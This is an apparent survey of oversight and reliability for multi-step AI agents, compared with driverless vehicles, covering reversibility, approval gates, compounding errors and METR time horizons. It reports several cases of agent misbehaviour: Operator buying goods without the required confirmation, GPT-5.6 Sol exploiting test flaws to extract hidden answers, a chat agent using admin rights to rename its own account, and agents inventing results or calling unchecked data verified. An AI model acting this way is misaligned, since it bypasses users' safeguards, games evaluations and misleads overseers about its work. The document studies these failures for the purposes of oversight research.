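# Oversight and Reliability of Multi-Step AI Agents in the Real World, with Vehicles and Transport as the Test Domain

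## Agents, chains of actions and forms of human oversight

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. It changes the booking, edits the file or turns the steering wheel itself, whereas a chatbot produces an answer and a person decides what to do with it. In human oversight, people watch agents and can correct or stop them. This is hard because most tasks take many actions, so an early mistake can spoil the later ones, and because some actions have effects that cannot be undone. Outsiders can examine both difficulties in transport, because its failures happen on public roads.

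### A trip in four steps

A traveller plans to drive to a port, take the noon ferry and meet a client on the other side in the evening. The client moves the meeting to two in the afternoon, and the traveller tells an assistant on her phone to rearrange the trip. The assistant finds the new time in her calendar, checks the traffic and finds that roadworks will stretch the drive to ninety minutes. It changes the ferry booking from noon to nine, then sends the car a route with a seven o'clock departure.

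No programmer wrote that sequence in advance, and *Inference after coding agents* (2026) uses this criterion to distinguish agents from workflows. Current usage mostly reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model chooses the actions and their order. If a programmer has fixed the order, the system is a workflow. The older textbook definition is wider and covers anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which includes a driverless car as well as the travel assistant.

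One action, together with the observation that follows it, is a step. Reading the calendar and getting back "two o'clock" is a step. The full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task is the trajectory. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) puts this in symbols. After t steps the trajectory is

τ_t = ((a₁, o₁), …, (a_t, o_t)),

where each a is an action and each o the observation that came back. The agent then draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the task x and on everything so far:

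a_{t+1} ~ π(· | x, τ_t).

The symbol π stands for the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Since each choice depends on the whole trajectory so far, an early misreading carries into later choices. If the assistant places the client's two o'clock in the wrong time zone, the traffic check, the ferry and the route can each be sensible for a meeting at the wrong hour. Even small error rates per step compound over a long chain.

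The wavy sign means that the agent samples an action, so the same request can lead to different trajectories on different days. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe an order-fulfilment agent that sometimes charges the credit card before it checks the stock and sometimes afterwards. Both routes can end in a correct order, but if the agent charges the card first and is interrupted before it checks the stock, the customer has paid for goods that may not be available. Similarly, an assistant that cancels the noon ferry before it has secured the nine o'clock one leaves the traveller without a booking for a few seconds.

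Researchers often draw an agent's operation as a loop of choosing, acting and observing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the loop "easy to draw and hard to validate". The model has to pick the right subgoal, fill in the details of each action correctly, notice when an observation is incomplete and stop for the right reason. Checking that the model used the right tool does not show that it did any of these things, or that anyone had authorised the action.

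### Actions that nobody can take back

The first two steps of the trip changed only what the assistant knew. *Revisable by Design* (2026) formalizes this distinction by dividing an agent's state into two parts, with its information and beliefs in one and the changes it has caused in the outside world in the other. Only the outside changes might need to be undone. An action is reversible if a later action can restore the earlier state, and irreversible if its effects cannot be repaired or can be repaired only at a prohibitive cost.

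*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have a full record of that state. The person or program doing the repair must already have the power to write it back without anyone else's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. The ferry change can meet the first two requirements and fail the third, since the company may have sold the noon space to another driver. The only remedy then is compensation, in this case a later crossing and a change fee. The route in the car is reversible until somebody drives it. A message telling the client "I arrive at one" is irreversible once she reads it, even if the assistant deletes it afterwards.

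Repair also becomes harder as time passes. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but also erased legitimate changes that a later writer had made.

The same authors sorted 536 tools available to software agents into five classes. The lowest class, for calls that only read, contains 333 of them. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are in the highest class, which includes every deliberate message to outsiders. These labels are provisional. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI help, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were higher. The share of irreversible tools is therefore uncertain, and careful people can disagree about a single tool.

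Reversibility is also separate from severity. A wrongly frozen bank account can be restored within a day and still make someone lose a house purchase. Reversibility mainly affects when oversight has to happen. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks may fail with agents whose actions are consequential and irreversible. A stop switch can only prevent actions the agent has not yet taken. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that rollback of outside effects such as payments was even rarer.

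### Software agents and driving systems

The travel assistant is an agent built around a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. By itself, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when developers let it request a tool by writing the tool's name, for instance "change booking", and the necessary details in a set format. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Each step takes seconds or minutes, and the available tools determine which actions the agent can take.

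SAE International's standard vocabulary, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis. That task comprises steering, accelerating and braking, detecting and classifying objects, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. It excludes choosing the destination and when to travel. Engineers commonly arrange the work as a cycle, repeated many times a second, of perception (what is around the car), prediction (where those things will move), planning (what path to take) and control (steering and brakes).

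In the ferry example, the assistant decides where the car goes and when. If the car has an ADS, that system would take over at the last step and do everything from there.

Driving systems and language-model agents differ in ways that limit any comparison. A driving system has a narrow set of actions and a fresh view of the road in every cycle, so it can often correct a momentary misperception in the next cycle. A language-model agent that misreads the time of an appointment will keep the wrong time unless it reads the calendar again. However, a software agent can usually pause without harm, unlike a car in moving traffic. A crash rate per mile therefore gives no estimate of how often a language model will make a booking error.

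The position of the human does carry over. In both settings, a person has to judge a machine's intended action from partial information, often after a long spell in which nothing went wrong. Driving offers unusually good evidence about how this works in practice. The consequences are physical and hard to dispute, and public agencies investigate incidents. Operators also count their vehicles' miles, so crash rates can be calculated. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) seven weeks after the event. The report gives the minute, the street, the question the vehicle sent to a remote worker and the worker's one-word reply.

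### Levels of driving automation

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does what.

| Level | Who drives | Who responds when the system fails or reaches its limits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | The human driver | The driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | The driver, while the system handles either steering or speed | The driver | Limited |
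| 2, partial | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road and supervises | The driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | The system | A person who must take over on request | Limited |
| 4, high | The system | The system | Limited |
| 5, full | The system | The system | Any road a human could manage |

Driverless taxis such as Waymo's are Level 4. "Limited" in the Level 4 row refers to the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds, hours and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

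Unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 4 system must be able to respond to trouble by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without human help. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder, but the standard also allows it to stop in its current lane, and a car stopped in a live lane can create other problems. The levels describe the roles that the designers intended and do not measure how well a system drives.

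People may still supervise or assist a Level 4 vehicle. During tests, a safety operator may sit inside to watch the system and take over if needed. A remote worker may also provide information or advice while the automated driving system (ADS) continues to drive, which is called remote assistance. In remote driving, the worker brakes, steers and accelerates in real time, so SAE International does not classify it as automation.

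Software agents have no agreed counterpart to the minimal risk condition. Halting the travel assistant after the ferry is cancelled but before the new one is booked leaves the traveller worse off than letting it finish, so whether it is safe to stop an agent depends on which step it has reached.

### Forms of oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) names four conditions a person must meet before their supervision lowers any risk. They must have causal power, meaning they can change what the system does or what follows from it. They must also know enough about the situation, control their own attention and actions, and intend to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) divides the same subject into more practical questions: whether the relevant signs are available, whether the overseer notices and understands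 them, whether that person has the authority and skill to act, and whether an intervention is feasible at that moment. The overseer therefore needs information, time, attention and authority, and each form of oversight depends on these in different ways.

- Approval before an action: the agent halts at an approval step until a person answers. The person must see what the action will change, have time to check it and be free to refuse.
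- Approval only when the agent asks: the agent carries on alone and refers doubtful cases to a human. It must recognise its own doubt, and the question must carry enough of the situation for someone with little time to answer well.
- Continuous watching with power to intervene: a person follows the system as it works. Attention must survive long uneventful stretches, and the controls must work faster than the harm develops.
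- Automatic monitors: a program checks the actions and raises an alarm or stops the agent. It must catch the dangerous cases with few false alarms, and each alarm must reach someone with the time and authority to act.
- Hard limits: the agent lacks a permission, cannot spend above a cap or cannot leave its operational design domain; in runtime assurance, a simple verified controller takes over at the edge of a safe region. People must have foreseen the danger, and the agent must have no way around the limit.
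- Review afterwards: people study logs and change the system. The logs must be complete, the reviewers must have time to study them and authority to order changes, and the first failure must be one that everybody can live with.

Approval looks like the strictest of these forms of oversight, but it is easy to undermine and protects nobody if the agent can skip it. Rabanser and colleagues recount how a newspaper columnist asked OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, to find cheap eggs. Operator bought some for $31.43 without asking him to confirm, although OpenAI's own safeguard required the user's confirmation before any purchase.

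Where the approval step does hold, the number of requests becomes a problem. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack and found that a gate on the less reversible actions would have asked for permission 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. That is tolerable for one ferry but tiresome for an office that runs hundreds of tasks a day. Nobody had to answer the requests in the replay, so the study did not measure how carefully people would have read them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people would soon stop reading them. They connect this "approval fatigue" to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able that operator is to step in when it fails. Their paper is a position paper, and its direct evidence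 on AI agents is still early and includes self-reports from programmers. The older research on automation behind it is much deeper, but its findings are mixed, since Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which operators caught the machine's errors.

One remedy is to direct human attention to the points where it can still change the outcome. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a human "in the loop" has no meaningful control if they see the wrong evidence or arrive after the change has happened, and that a read-only step may need no interruption. On that principle, the agent should check the calendar and the traffic without notifying the traveller, but ask one clear question before changing the ferry booking.

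The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the EU AI Act's oversight requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand and monitor the system, stay aware of the human tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt "in a safe state". These requirements cover the overseer's information and authority in some detail, but address attention only through the warning about over-reliance. They do not mention how long the overseer has to decide, and the power to reverse an output helps only to the extent that the output can be reversed.

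Driving also leaves less time for human approval. The assistant can wait an hour for an answer about the ferry with little harm, but a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 27 metres in two seconds, so no one can approve its braking in advance. A driverless fleet therefore has to rely on hard limits, automatic monitors, questions to remote staff when a vehicle is stuck, and review afterwards. Someone may also watch the fleet, but Sterz and colleagues use that job as their example of work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders.

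## How errors compound over a chain of actions

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. The probability that all n steps succeed is then p^n. At a step accuracy of 0.95, all four steps of the ferry trip come out right 81% of the time. A twenty-step task at the same accuracy succeeds only 36% of the time.

The same relation gives the length of task that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. If H is that length, then p^H = s. Taking logarithms gives H ln p = ln s, so

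H = ln s / ln p.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the formula under these assumptions. It gives the following lengths, in steps:

| Step accuracy | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 | 4 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

For accuracies close to 1, ln p is nearly equal to −(1 − p), so the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step. Halving the error rate doubles this length. Raising accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the chain tenfold, though it can look like stalled progress because the single-step score rises by less than one percentage point. The last column matters more for an agent that makes payments or moves a vehicle. Even an agent that gets 999 of every 1,000 steps right can take only about ten steps before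 its chance of a mistake exceeds 1%.

The formula assumes that every step has the same accuracy, that steps fail independently, and that the first mistake is fatal. Sinha and colleagues present it as an illustration, and their own experiment contradicts the assumption of constant accuracy.

### Following a plan for a long time

The researchers needed a long but easy task, so they gave a language model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Because the model was given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needed (the dictionary), the task tested only execution, which means carrying out steps that someone else has chosen.

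A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. A falling score per turn therefore reflects new mistakes rather than earlier ones carried forward.

The researchers ran seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best performer, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without an error. The formula gives a step accuracy of about 0.955 for a 50% length of 15, well below the model's accuracy on the first turn. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no knowledge that they would be more likely to have.

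Accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. This could have been because the model's context, which is everything it reads before it answers, grew longer, or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers filled the earlier turns with invented answers, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose.

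Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for this second effect, in which a model makes more mistakes when its history contains its earlier ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was free of errors, but they also got worse when it contained them. The suggested explanation is that developers train language models to continue text in the most likely way, and a series of bad answers is most likely to continue with another bad answer.

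Reasoning before each step stopped earlier errors from lowering the Qwen3 models' accuracy. In thinking mode, where they write out intermediate work before answering, the models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reinforcement learning had rewarded getting the task right instead of continuing the text. It may also be because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. In the traces the researchers read, the models worked on the new turn without referring to their old answers. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that do not reason, which fits the second explanation. Asking a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem, and ordinary models prompted to reason step by step still got worse as errors accumulated.

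Written reasoning also raised the number of steps that a model could do in one go. The researchers gave each model many words at once and looked for the most words it could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These were leading models in 2025, so the ranking is old, but the gap between six and several hundred is large enough to matter to anyone building an agent.

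Rearranging a trip is very different from adding numbers from a list. A booking agent has many possible actions and more than one acceptable plan, and it can sometimes correct its mistakes, but this experiment gave no credit for correction. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks. However, they also found self-conditioning in three more realistic agent benchmarks, including one that simulates web shopping.

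### Drift in driving systems that learn by imitation

Driving researchers met a related problem decades earlier. In imitation learning, engineers record an expert's driving and train a network to choose the same steering in the same situation. An early example is Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that he described in 1989. It computed a steering direction for a converted van from a coarse camera image of the road.

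Pomerleau noticed that recordings of competent drivers hardly ever show what to do near the edge of the lane, because those drivers stay near the middle. A network that learns from the recordings may steer slightly too far left, reach a position missing from them, steer worse there and drift further. To fill this gap, Pomerleau used a computer to alter the camera images so that the road looked as it would from an off-centre van, and paired each altered image with the steering that would bring the van back. He did this rather than ask drivers to swerve on purpose, because the network might then have learned to swerve.

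Covariate shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its training. A driving model trained to imitate human drivers causes this shift itself, because its steering determines what the camera records next.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let a drive have T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's choice in the situations that the expert's driving produces, and let J be the expected total cost. Then

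J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of T because one mistake can affect every later decision. The chance that the learner has made at least one mistake by decision t is at most tε. After a mistake, it may be in situations that its training never covered, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost of 1 at every decision. Adding up tε over all T decisions gives about T²ε/2, which is within the bound. With 1,000 decisions and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the sum is about 50. If each mistake cost 1 and the learner recovered immediately, the expected cost would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the drive would quadruple the first figure but only double the second.

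In the worst case, total error grows with the square of the number of actions. Ross and Bagnell showed that this happens in some problems, but their result does not show that it happens in ordinary driving.

The growth is linear under two conditions. The learner must have the low error rate ε in the situations that its own driving produces, and a single mistake must add at most a fixed amount u to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. In that case

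J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published a method for meeting the first condition in 2011. They called it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, and it works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let that policy drive, at first perhaps sharing control with the expert, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
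4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

Each new policy learns from the situations that earlier policies got into. Over many rounds, the policies' average error, with each policy tested in the situations it gets into itself, approaches the error of the best single policy on all the collected data. At least one policy must therefore do about that well in the situations it gets into. This is the kind of error rate that the linear bound requires, provided that the network can imitate the expert in those situations. In a racing video game, DAgger produced a policy that no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds, while training on extra laps of ordinary expert recordings brought no improvement.

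The second condition is harder to meet on a real road. If the expert could steer back into the lane within seconds, u is small. After a collision, u may be as large as the cost of the whole remaining drive, and the bound is then quadratic again. DAgger also requires somebody to let an unfinished policy make mistakes, which is dangerous in traffic, though not in a game.

The parallel with self-conditioning is only partial. The imitating driver goes wrong after a mistake because the situation is unfamiliar, whereas the language model seems to go wrong because it continues a familiar pattern. The remedies are more alike, since both train the learner on its own behavior. Sinha and colleagues cite earlier work that used reinforcement learning in this way to teach a language model to correct its mistakes instead of adding to them.

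### METR's time horizons and the half-life model

Counting steps is a good way to measure the length of a running-total task but a poor way to measure real tasks, because one agent may need ten actions where another needs forty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long a person takes to do it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. They called the task length at which that curve crosses 50% the 50% time horizon, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

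METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of its measurements, reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, carried the step formula over to these data. He supposed that an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of human time. A task would behave like this if it consisted of many equal parts and failing any one of them were fatal. Success then declines exponentially, as a radioactive substance does, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life:

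S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The half-life also determines all the other horizons. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it.

The 80% prediction is easy to compare with measurements.

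| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Ord had the Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures when he proposed the model, and he reasonably considered 0.25 close to 0.32 in such noisy data. The GPT-5 figures fit less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relayed them from METR on a web forum. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures, from METR's original task suite, do not fit at all. Estimates for individual models are uncertain, but in all three cases the agents fail more often on fairly short tasks than a constant failure rate would suggest.

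### Mixed difficulty and repaired mistakes

By February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had given up the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, had convinced him. In that distribution

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where λ sets the time scale and k the shape. The failure rate falls during a task if k is below 1, stays constant if k equals 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is nearer to the recent measurements.

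The same curve can arise without agents becoming more dependable the longer they work, because tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty. For example, an agent with a half-life of 30 minutes on one kind of task and 8 hours on another, tested on an equal mixture of the two, would have an overall success rate of 80% at about 20 minutes and 50% at about 91 minutes. The ratio of these times is 0.22, although the failure rate within each task is constant. Most of the long tasks that the agent completes are of the easier kind. Ord had already raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

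In METR's data, an agent's chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed in all six runs on only about one task in 64.

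*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that a horizon curve alone is not enough to tell whether an agent's failure rate falls over the course of a task. If a curve of the type METR fits is shallow enough, a mix of tasks with constant failure rates can reproduce it exactly, and so can a mix of tasks with rising failure rates. Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. If a task has a constant failure rate and the agent completes it with probability p, two independent attempts both succeed with probability p², which is also the agent's chance of completing a task of the same kind that is twice as long. So if every task has a constant failure rate, the rate at which both attempts succeed at a given task length should equal the ordinary success rate at twice that length, even if failure rates differ between tasks. The two rates match at more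 than twice the length if failure rates fall within tasks, and at less than twice the length if they rise.

In METR's newer data, the median across models corresponds to a factor of about 1.6. None of Zhao's main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the results pointed to a rising rate. The evidence for a rise is weaker on the newer suite, where it disappears for all ten of the strongest models if the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with human testers. Zhao's reading also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, but METR never observed the same task at two lengths. Difficulty for an agent might instead grow faster than the time a human needs. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants carried out much of the derivation, which Zhao then checked. The finding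 that METR's curves do not show agents becoming less likely to fail as a task goes on seems safer than the finding of a rising rate.

If an agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes, only a fraction (1 − p)(1 − r) of steps ends the attempt, and the 50% length becomes roughly 0.69 / ((1 − p)(1 − r)). At a step accuracy of 0.99, an agent that repairs nine mistakes in ten has a 50% length of about 693 steps instead of 69, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none. Kwa, West and colleagues attribute the growth of METR's horizons partly to agents getting better at adapting to their mistakes.

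If the repair rate r stays constant throughout a task, the chance of success still declines exponentially, but more slowly than without repair. The failure rate falls during the task only if the agent gets better at repair or makes fewer mistakes over time. Self-conditioning tends to raise it. An agent can repair a mistake only if it notices the mistake and the action is reversible, so repair does little for a payment or a collision. How much repair helps also depends partly on when the first error occurs in a run.

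People may be better than AI agents at correcting errors. In the data that Ord first examined, people succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded at about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Better error correction would explain this difference, but so would a mixture of more and less able people.

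### The latest horizons and their limits

METR's task suite has too few hard tasks to measure the newest models precisely. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, it estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks, which left few that could show its upper limit. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

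Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test or broke its rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected such behaviour at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

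METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, with evidence from its tests of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports second-hand that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a human about one work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new suite includes much longer tasks, so the old 16-hour warning does not apply to it directly, but the full title of METR's report still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". METR also tested models on work that calls for judgment. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, Newsroom America, 2026).

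These horizons don't transfer to driving. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving, computer use and other fields, with less robust data for many of them. It reports similar exponential trends across these fields, but the horizons themselves differ greatly in length.

Horizon estimates are least certain at high reliability. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, at one-twentieth of the length given by METR's curve, and that the data do not show which is right. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Even 99% reliability is a modest requirement for an agent whose mistakes nobody can undo.

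Ord described the constant failure rate as a null hypothesis, a default that evidence could overturn, and independence between steps is best treated the same way. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) are similarly cautious about METR's growth rate, accepting it as a measurement but not as a settled law. They leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

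The half-life model can be a useful default for interpreting results from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under the model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so the expected rate for the longer tasks is only 21%. Agents may have beaten that rate by correcting their own errors. But success also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, so differences in difficulty might explain the gap on their own.

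## Where errors enter: 95 failed agent runs

Success rates and time horizons measure how often agents fail. An overseer also needs to know where in a run errors begin, to decide when to look and what to check. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs back from the visible result to the step where the failure began.

### Fault, error and failure

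The terms fault, error and failure come from the engineering of dependable computers. A fault is a possible cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure occurs when the system doesn't deliver what it was supposed to. Suppose the travel assistant reads the time of the client's two o'clock meeting in the wrong time zone. The misreading is the fault, the wrong hour in the assistant's plan is the error, and the failure occurs when the traveller misses the meeting. If the assistant rereads the calendar and corrects the hour in time, there is no failure.

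For each run, the study fills in an episode record with these main parts:

- Origin: the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure.
- Propagation: the later steps that reuse the wrong information, and the parts of the system it spreads to.
- Detection: who or what flagged a problem, if anyone did.
- Response: what the agents did next, such as retrying or making a new plan, and whether this removed the wrong information.
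- Consequence: the wrong or missing result at the end.

Of the 95 failed runs, 44 fit the label "incorrect verification". Failure analyses often stop at a label like this, but the faults in these runs are of five different kinds, including invented facts, misread observations and garbled handovers between agents. A verifier would have had to check something different for each kind.

### An agent that waited 81 turns

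The study's running example comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates a software company. An agent running on Amazon's Nova Pro model had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. Its second browser action opened the user administration page. Seven actions later, it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people with that name.

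The agent guessed two web addresses and ran two searches, all without success. It then opened a private message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". It answered each of the next 81 prompts to continue by saying that it was waiting for Alex Turner, until the run ended after 22 minutes. It had copied nothing, and its account still had the wrong name.

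The failure began when the agent decided to alter the directory instead of searching it. The agent then sent its message to the wrong recipient and wrongly believed that Alex had received the question. The directory listing and the message header both showed evidence of these mistakes, but the agent checked neither, so the detection and response fields are empty.

Wang and colleagues suggest three controls for this case: a rule limiting the agent to reading the directory, a check comparing the recipient with the intended person, and a stall rule that calls for help after a set number of identical turns. Only two of the agent's 98 actions changed anything outside the agent, so a control on such changes would have had few actions to inspect.

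### Early faults and late symptoms

The 95 runs come from two other public collections. Who&When supplied 88, in which teams of agents answer questions that require web searches or work with files. Of these, 29 use Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs several specialised agents, and 59 use CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of "experts". The remaining seven come from a smaller collection, MAD. A separate instance of Anthropic's Claude read each run in full and filled in 38 fields according to a written protocol, citing the relevant step or line for each event.

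In the Who&When runs, the median fault entered 18% of the way through. The visible symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps later, or 67% of the length of the run. Most faults arose while the agents were carrying out an action (34 of the 95 runs) or planning (24). In 71 runs, the first error was in the agents' own understanding of the task, such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page showed.

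In 42% of the failed runs, agents had adequate information but made the wrong decision. In another 26%, they made something up, such as the result of a lookup they had never performed. Thirteen runs were wrong from the start, mostly because a CaptainAgent manager had given its team a garbled version of the question or a different question.

### Contrary evidence that agents ignored

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the agents' own record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. In 32 of these, the evidence was there by the time the error entered. In 88% of the 68 runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually an agent had received it and never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on anyway. One verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

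A deviation was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs (31%), most often by the agent that made the error or by its orchestrator. No response fully removed the wrong information, and only four removed part of it. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the agents to loop, so the loop returned in another form.

This result is partly explained by the study's including only failed runs. If a response had removed the decisive error, the run would probably have succeeded and would not have been in the sample. Failed runs alone also cannot show whether ignoring evidence is linked to failure, since successful agents might ignore just as much.

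*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison, with 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs of coding agents that work through a command line. Visible error signals appeared in 72% of failed runs and 74% of successful ones, but agents responded to at least one signal in only 37% of the failed runs, compared with 92% of the successful ones. Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. Responding to error signals is therefore associated with success, though some tasks may have errors that are easier to understand and repair.

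The timing is similar too. Half of the failed coding runs, which had a median length of 27 steps, had made their decisive error by step 7. The first visible sign came at around step 16. In one run, a command to enter the repository's folder failed silently at step 2. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong folder and received no error message about it until step 23. A language model drafted all these labels and people finalised them, so the finding that errors start early does not depend on unchecked machine labels.

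### Which controls could have reached the errors

For each of the 95 runs, the annotator also judged which controls could have detected the error and reached the affected part of the system. More than one control could apply to the same run.

| Control | What it does | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
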